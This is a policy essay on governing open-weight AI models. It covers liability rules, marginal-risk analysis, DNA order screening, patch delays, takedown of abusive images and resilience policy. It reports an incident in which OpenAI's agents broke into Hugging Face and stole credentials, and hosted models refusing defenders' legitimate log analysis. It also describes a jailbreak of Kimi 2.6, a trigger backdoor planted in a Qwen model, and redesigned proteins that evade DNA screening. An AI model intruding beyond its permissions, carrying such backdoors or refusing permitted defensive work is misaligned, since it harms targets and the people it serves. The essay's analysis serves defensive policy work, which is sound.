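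Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed punitive damages for near misses in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A company cannot pay for a catastrophe that bankrupts it or destroys the courts, so Weil would have it pay extra after a smaller accident that could have become one. Suppose that a release carries a one-in-a-million risk of a $10 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $10 million. If it also has a 10% chance of causing a smaller accident of the same kind, punitive damages of $100 million for that accident would give the developer the right incentive:

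0.1 × $100 million = $10 million

The court would have to estimate the probability of something that never happened, and experts could easily disagree by a factor of a hundred. The US Supreme Court has also indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. If the accident itself cost $2 million, an award of $100 million would be fifty times as much. Larger awards also would not deter the company in the earlier example, which has $50 million and could not pay them.

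Joint liability lets a victim collect the full amount from any one of several responsible parties, who can then seek contributions from the others. The EU directive allows this, so a victim could recover everything from a developer even if the modifier had vanished. Under the AI LEAD Act's narrower rule, each party pays only for the share of the harm its own conduct caused. The EU rule compensates victims better, but it may make a developer pay for harm that was mostly someone else's fault.

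### Evidence from other industries

Studies of other industries show that liability changes behaviour, though not always for the better. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2004) estimated that American "no-fault" laws, which limit a driver's liability for accidents, increased traffic deaths by about 6%. It also found that deaths rose when more drivers had insurance, which suggests that people take less care when somebody else will pay.

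Evidence from medicine is less encouraging, because the threat of lawsuits apparently led doctors to provide more care without making patients measurably safer. Active-duty patients cannot sue American military hospitals for negligent treatment, but their relatives can. Frakes and Gruber used this difference in *Defensive Medicine* (2019) and found suggestive evidence that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients.

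Compulsory insurance has worked well in at least one hazardous industry. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) studies a Texas insurance requirement that made it harder for oil and gas producers to escape cleanup costs through bankruptcy. Small producers' environmental records improved substantially, and much of the production moved to larger companies with better records.

In all three settings, victims or regulators usually know whom to hold responsible, because a driver is at the scene, a hospital keeps records, and an oil well has a fixed location. Liability will probably deter the makers of copied models less, unless investigators become much better at tracing them.

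### The burden on open-weight developers

Liability for derivatives could also discourage useful releases. In *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue that a rule can apply equally to all developers and still burden those who publish weights the most, because users can modify an open model to produce illegal material. They prefer that governments act further downstream, and they thought there was limited evidence that open models added to existing risks. The evidence about hacking has since become stronger, but their point about unequal burdens still holds.

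An open-weight developer earns little from most of the people who benefit from its model. If it has to pay for all the harm but receives only a small part of the benefit, it may withhold a model that would have done more good than harm. Galasso and Luo described a similar effect in medical implants in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022). Innovation in implants fell sharply after suppliers of the plastics used in them became much more exposed to lawsuits over devices that other companies had made. Congress later gave such suppliers special protection.

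In *Responsibility follows control*, published on dri.es, the founder of the free website software Drupal replies that each party should answer for the decisions it controls. Developers control training, testing and release, product builders control what a model can access, and users control deliberate misuse. He compares this with drink-driving, where the driver is responsible but, in many American states, a bar can also be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone.

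The comparison supports some liability for developers, since the bar pays for harm that a customer caused after leaving. But the barman can see the customer, while a developer does not know who will download its model. A court could still examine what the developer controlled: whether it tested what people could turn the model into, whether it filtered out dangerous knowledge when it could do so cheaply, and whether it released the weights despite a bad test result. Negligence suits this approach better than strict liability, because a developer that took these steps would not have to pay for every later crime.

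Liability based on control also has to cover a developer's decision to give up control of a model. If developers were liable only for copies they could still monitor, a company could reduce its liability by publishing a dangerous model instead of hosting it.

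## Controls where the harm is done

A victim who sues over a copied model often cannot prove which model the criminal used. Some controls work whichever model was used. For example, a company that makes DNA can refuse a dangerous order, and a website can delete an abusive picture. But these controls cost money and inconvenience lawful users, so a government needs to know how much harm copied models add and where they add it.

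### The marginal-risk framework

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed six steps for estimating the marginal risk of open-weight models compared with web searches, older software or hosted models. It adapted them from threat analysis in computer security. The table applies the steps to two cases.

| Step | Biology: an untrained person tries to make a known virus | Hacking: a small criminal group breaks into company networks |
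|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | One or two people with little money, no laboratory experience and a model stripped of its refusals | A few people with modest skills and a model on their own or rented machines |
| 2. Describe the existing risk | Published genomes, textbooks, web searches and hosted models | Automated scanners, attack kits and hosted models |
| 3. Describe the existing defences | Screening of DNA orders, disease monitoring, some vaccines | Software updates, several layers of network defences, rewards for reporting flaws |
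| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | A trial with mid-2025 models found no clear benefit to novices | Open-weight models build working attacks in tests; there are few recorded cases |
| 5. Ask how easily defences can adapt | Screening software can improve within months, but vaccines can take years | Companies can write repairs quickly, but users install them slowly |
| 6. State the uncertainties | Newer models may give better laboratory advice | Defenders may not get strong tools first, or may not use them |

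Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier misuse studies against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. Researchers might show, for example, that a model gave accurate information about a dangerous virus, but not check whether the same information was already on the internet. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues also assessed two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, since attackers and defenders had both used such tools for years. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images, because an adapted open-weight model made it much easier for a non-expert to depict a particular person.

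The framework does not settle whether a developer should release a model. Its creators acknowledge that it provides no way to weigh the benefits of openness against the added risk, and that it covers only dangers someone has already thought of.

### Evidence on the biological case

The best evidence on novices comes from a 2025 trial by the research organisation Active Site, in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks like those involved in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Some could use language models and the rest had only the internet. About 5% of those with models and 7% of those without completed the core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group with models did somewhat better on most individual tasks, so the trial does not rule out a small benefit.

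The trial's reassuring result may not hold for models released in 2026. Biologists often attribute such results to a lack of tacit knowledge, the manual skill that people learn by doing and can't get from text, and better models would do little to change that. But SecureBio and RAND studied the participants' conversations and found that the models had also often given wrong advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. A more accurate model could remove that second obstacle.

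RAND also tested whether seven AI agents could choose and operate the specialised software and databases that biologists use. mattsbiodefense (2026), in *Five Things*, reports that the leading models chose a suitable tool about 80% of the time but repeatedly failed when they had to combine their choices into a realistic project. A simple calculation shows why. If a project needed ten such choices and each had an independent 80% chance of being right, the agent would get all ten right only about 11% of the time:

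0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107

The open-weight model GLM-5.1 did best on the tasks it received, while Anthropic's hosted models refused most of theirs. The marginal risk of an open-weight model therefore depends on what it is compared with. It offers help that a user would not get from a hosted model that refuses, but nobody has shown that it helps a novice make a virus any more than a web search does.

### Evidence on the hacking case

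A Lawfare article describes an intrusion in which the attacker used two hosted models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The attacker often gave Claude only vague instructions, and the model found exposed services, wrote attack code and collected data. The article's author thinks that Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that people can run on their own machines, would now do as well, though this is an expert's opinion and not a test result. The marginal risk from such a model is smaller in one respect, because the hosted models' safeguards had not stopped the attacker either, but running a local copy would give an attacker more secrecy.

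The low estimate from 2024 depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools and on the balance between attack and defence not changing dramatically. GLM-5.3's success at turning public Firefox fixes into working attacks weakens both assumptions. The marginal risk now looks significant for publicly known flaws that many users have not yet fixed. It is probably still smaller for unknown flaws in well-defended systems, where open-weight models have done worse in tests.

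### Recorded misuse of open-weight text models

People have misused open-weight text models, but the recorded cases are much less dramatic than the laboratory demonstrations. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, reported that emails to government officials carried malicious software called LAMEHUG. The program used Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder to generate commands to run on the infected computers. CERT-UA linked it, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence. The program reached Qwen through Hugging Face's online service, so in this case a company could have cut off access.

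That September the security company Recorded Future reported that CopyCop, a Russian influence network, was running altered versions of Meta's Llama 3 on its own machines to write articles for fake news sites. The network had previously relied on OpenAI's hosted models, which makes it a rare documented example of a group moving from a monitored service to a private copy. Criminals have also sold access to models stripped of their safeguards. In 2025 Cato Networks found that one product sold under the name WormGPT was built on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral.

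Some supposed attacks turned out to be research. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found PromptLock, ransomware that used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to write its code. PromptLock was a prototype that researchers at New York University had made for a study, and it had no known victims.

Other demonstrations show what a model will write, not what people do with it. CBS News reports that the security company Mindgard spent a week getting around the safeguards of Moonshot's Kimi 2.6, which then produced instructions for bombs and nerve agents and offered a plan for a biological attack. It also set up an assistant with fewer restrictions than its own. Nobody carried out an attack, and instructions written by a model may not work.

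| Evidence | Model | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| LAMEHUG, 2025 | Qwen2.5-Coder | Attackers used an open-weight model against a government |
| CopyCop, 2025 | Altered Llama 3 | A propaganda network ran its own copies |
| WormGPT on Mixtral, 2025 | Mixtral | Criminals sold access to an open-weight model |
| PromptLock, 2025 | gpt-oss-20b | Researchers could build such ransomware |
| Mindgard's test, 2026 | Kimi 2.6 | A tester could get dangerous text from the model |

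The record of open-weight misuse is probably incomplete, because investigators can find evidence from a private copy only if they seize a computer or examine malicious software that contacts the model. A short list of cases therefore does not show that such misuse is rare, nor does it support claims that it is already common or catastrophic.

### How a supplier checks a DNA order

Making a virus from a computer file requires the virus's genetic material. Laboratories usually order synthetic DNA online by specifying its sequence of nucleotides, the four chemical "letters" of the genetic code. Screening happens before the supplier makes the DNA.

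The supplier's software splits the ordered DNA sequence into overlapping segments and compares each with databases of known organisms and toxins. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security explains that, under the 2024 US framework, a segment was a "sequence of concern" if its best match was to a regulated pathogen or toxin, unless the identical sequence also occurred in an unregulated organism. That exception matters because related organisms share many genes. The software also compares the proteins the DNA would produce, since different DNA sequences can encode the same protein.

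The length of the window affects what the software can catch. The 2024 framework initially set it at 200 nucleotides and was due to shorten it to 50 in October 2026. An order of 1,000 nucleotides contains 951 overlapping windows of 50, but there are 4⁵⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible sequences of that length, so an exact match is very unlikely to occur by chance. A much shorter window would produce many more false alarms.

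If the software flags an order, a specialist looks at the sequence and the supplier checks the customer. A university virologist may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus, while someone with no laboratory probably does not. The supplier then ships the order, asks for more information or refuses. US guidance described by ASPR, the federal agency for health emergencies, also recommends that everyone who transfers such material keep records, which would help investigators if something went wrong.

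### Tests with disguised orders

In 2006 a reporter for The Guardian bought a 78-nucleotide fragment of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a London home. The fragment was harmless, but the supplier had not recognized it. Screening software with a 50-nucleotide window would have covered the fragment, but software with a 200-nucleotide window could still have missed it. The larger DNA manufacturers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common screening procedure, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*.

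A later test suggests that voluntary screening still had serious weaknesses. In 2023, with the FBI's approval, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, using simple methods to disguise the fragments. Thirty-six filled the orders. The researchers did not assemble the virus, which would have taken considerable skill, and an unknown buyer might have faced more questions than they did. But the result shows that a supplier's claim to screen its orders is weak evidence that it screens them well.

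AI could make dangerous sequences easier to disguise. Screening against a database works when a dangerous sequence resembles a known one, but protein-design software can change much of a protein's sequence while trying to preserve its shape and function. In an October 2025 study in *Science*, a Microsoft-led team including Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz used open-source tools of this kind to create more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern. The four screening programs they tested missed many of the variants.

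The researchers alerted the screening companies and helped them repair the software before publication. Afterwards, the programs caught on average about 97% of the variants most likely to have kept the original's function. Redesigned proteins often don't work at all, and Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* stresses that the test was done entirely on computers and did not show that any of the designs would be dangerous.

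The remaining 3% is less alarming if suppliers report what they catch. Someone who submitted 20 variants, each with an independent 3% chance of escaping detection, would get at least one through with probability

1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.46

But that person would also trigger about 19 alerts. Any investigation would depend on someone collecting those alerts, especially if the orders went to different companies.

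DNA screening will also need further updates. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) discuss this in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, written for Sentinel Bio, which funds work on screening. They warn that checking gene-length orders is insufficient because new methods can assemble genomes from shorter pieces, and that AI agents may defeat many current procedures unless suppliers update them. Although they support screening, they say they would give it a lower priority if technical progress made it less reliable.

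### Which laws require screening

The United States introduced its first DNA screening policy with outside verification and penalties on 5 November 2026. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, describes the rules. Anyone who receives federal money for the life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more, verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will verify the screening software and test suppliers with disguised orders, so suppliers will no longer vouch for themselves. The software providers will also report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI, which could help investigators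 connect orders placed with several companies.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. Except during limited offline use, a new machine must refuse any job that verified software has not authorised. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, even if only one of its researchers was responsible.

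These penalties work through federal funding, so a private company or an individual with no grant can still buy from an uncertified supplier. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports several experts' reservations. Esvelt points out that someone could order many pieces shorter than 50 nucleotides from different suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the policy leaves older benchtop machines in use, and that people can alter a pathogen without ordering synthetic DNA. Both still support screening, and Esvelt expects the policy to make misuse harder. The policy takes effect in stages and applies fully from October 2027.

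Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening to the rest of the American market, and NTI wants Congress to combine them. Many manufacturers support such a law because companies that screen now compete with others that save money by not screening. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined American DNA manufacturers in signing a letter supporting mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). AI companies have an interest in controls that fall on another industry, but the DNA manufacturers would have to comply with mandatory screening themselves.

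Among other governments, the UK published voluntary guidance in October 2024, and the European Commission proposed mandatory screening in its draft Biotech Act in December 2025. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, also discusses an initiative in New Zealand. Hopkins suggests that American rules may spread screening abroad, since foreign suppliers will want to sell to American laboratories. The rules may work this way for suppliers with many American customers, but they give little incentive to a supplier that serves only its own region.

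China is the most important country for screening outside the United States, because it has about 34% of the world's suppliers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. The article recommends that the two governments discuss screening in their talks on AI. An agreement on screening would be easier to check than one on testing models, since either government could place disguised orders with the other's suppliers. It would also require little of AI developers in either country.

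The cost of screening appears modest, and free screening software already exists. The evidence for the size of the benefit is weaker. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), by ARI, an advocacy group that favours mandatory screening, cites a British analysis that put the security benefit at about £3.50 for every £1 spent, but any such figure depends on a guess about the chance of an attack.

### How Hugging Face's responders used GLM-5.2

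Some of the controls that protect targets from hacking rely on AI. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face by using a malicious dataset to run code on a machine that processes uploads. They then stole credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company noticed the intrusion because a language model that was already sorting its security alerts found a pattern in them.

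The responders then had to reconstruct what the attackers had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first gave the log, which was full of real attack commands, to leading hosted models, which refused much of the work. Fortune (2026) identifies these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers. AI agents built on the model worked out the sequence of events, identified the stolen credentials and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours, while such work usually takes days. OpenAI confirms that the reconstruction was already under way with open-source models when its staff made contact.

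Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials and the attackers' data inside the company, which would have been harder with a hosted model, even a less restricted one. The Indian Express reports that other security researchers had also complained about refusals by Anthropic's models.

This is good evidence that an open-weight model can be valuable to a defender, though it is one company's account of one incident. Hugging Face has unusual expertise, its own hardware and a commercial interest in open models. The company says the incident is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advises choosing and testing a model before an attack.

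Such testing matters because a defender takes on work that a hosted provider would otherwise do. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* summarises guidance in which Microsoft and Nvidia recommend checking a digital signature to confirm that a model file is the one its developer published. Behavioural tests may miss tampering. The security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and one rented chip to hide a backdoor in a small Qwen model. The altered model leaked a project's credentials when a particular trigger appeared.

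### The time organisations take to repair known flaws

GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face after the break-in. Preventing a break-in usually depends on a slower process, in which a software company writes a repair and thousands of organisations install it. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* studied flaws that attackers were known to be using. Organisations had left 85% of these flaws unrepaired 30 days after a repair became available, and took about 55 days to repair half. Attackers typically began scanning the internet for newly listed flaws within five days.

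AI would help most by speeding up the installation of repairs, as an invented example illustrates. Suppose that a company takes 10 days to write a repair and its customers take 55 days to install it, so they are exposed for 65 days. If AI cuts the writing to one day, the exposure falls by 14%, to 56 days. If customers instead install the repair in half the time, it falls by 42%, to 37.5 days. Faster discovery of flaws may even make matters worse for a while, because every new repair adds to the customers' backlog.

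Organisations also put off repairs because an update can break other software or interrupt their work. Governments can reduce some of these delays. Since 2021 the US cybersecurity agency CISA has set deadlines for civilian federal agencies to repair flaws on its list of those that attackers are known to exploit, normally two weeks for new ones. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to provide security updates, and its main duties are due to apply from December 2027. Governments can take both measures without knowing which model an attacker has, and the measures also protect against attackers who use no AI.

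### Removing abusive images

Much of the harm from fake sexual images comes from their distribution, which websites can act on even when they can't control the model. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, made it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic images made with AI. The maximum prison sentence is two years if the image depicts an adult and three if it depicts a child.

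Since 19 May 2026, the Act has also required websites and apps that mainly carry users' content to provide a way to request removal. After a valid request, the platform has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission can seek fines from companies that do not comply.

An experiment from before the Act suggests that a legal duty can make a large difference to whether platforms remove images. In 2024 Li Qiwei and colleagues at the University of Michigan posted 50 AI-made nude images of invented people on X. They reported 25 as breaches of copyright, which American law gives platforms a strong reason to act on, and X removed all of them within 25 hours. They reported the other 25 under X's own rule against non-consensual nudity, and X removed none in three weeks. The experiment covered one site and few images, and it does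 not measure compliance with the new law. The Commission could repeat it cheaply to find out whether platforms meet the 48-hour deadline.

Removal has limits that a shorter deadline can't fix. A victim must first find the image, and people can keep sharing it in private messages, which the duty largely misses. Kapoor and colleagues mention StopNCII, which helps several platforms block known images by comparing codes calculated from them. This spares the victim from reporting each copy, but only on participating platforms. The deadline also creates a risk for lawful speech, because a platform that faces a fine for keeping an image but no penalty for removing one has a reason to delete images before checking the requests. Someone could use false requests to suppress a news photograph or lawful adult material.

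### Prosecuting the people responsible

Prosecution addresses the act directly and places no burden on lawful users of a model. It suits image abuse fairly well, because the person responsible is often someone the victim knows, and police can search that person's devices for the images.

Prosecution works less well against ransomware gangs in countries that won't extradite them, and it can't undo a biological attack. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States and infected another 17. Cleaning the contaminated postal buildings cost over $200 million, according to Hindustan Times. The FBI did not publicly name its suspect until 2008. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense has warned that AI-designed agents could escape the methods investigators now use to trace them, according to Homeland Security Newswire. The threat of prison may still deter people who expect to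 survive and be caught, but it offers little protection against those who expect to die or avoid capture.

### Resilience or restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think policy should concentrate on controls where the harm is done. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argue for resilience, which means improving society's ability to prevent, absorb and recover from harm, and they are sceptical of attempts to restrict powerful models to a few organisations. They would, for example, place safeguards against email fraud with the email provider, because a model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish marketing from fraud, while the provider can see the sender, the links and the number of recipients.

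They also think restrictions make society more fragile. If safety depends on nobody else obtaining a capability, one leak or foreign release defeats the policy and leaves defenders who relied on it unprepared. Restrictions would also concentrate power in the companies allowed to hold the models. The short lag between hosted and open-weight models supports the point about fragility, and Hugging Face's experience shows how depending on a few providers can fail at a bad moment.

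The main reply is Amodei's warning that a biological attack may be quick while defence takes years. Anthropic's July 2026 statement cites Operation Warp Speed, the American COVID-19 vaccine programme, as a best case. Even so, the first of those vaccines won approval about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, and producing and distributing enough doses took much longer. If a model let someone prepare an attack within weeks, a society that waited to respond would suffer most of the harm before its defences were ready.

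This is a strong objection to relying on vaccines, but some biological defences work before anyone knows which pathogen to expect. Screening can stop an order for DNA, and better ventilation, stocks of masks and prepared hospitals would slow many diseases. Gronvall, who supports screening, wants more money for such preparations because they would also help in a natural pandemic. These preparations also take years, so restricting the most dangerous biological capabilities could still gain useful time. The argument for putting resilience first is much stronger in hacking and image abuse, where dangerous models are already public and defenders can adapt faster.

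A government that chooses resilience also has to pay for it, and governments often haven't. NIST has to write the new screening standards, verify the software and test suppliers, but the American policy makes these duties subject to available funding. Monrad and colleagues consider secure benchtop synthesisers necessary for the whole system to work, but as far as they could tell in November 2026, nobody was working full-time on securing them.
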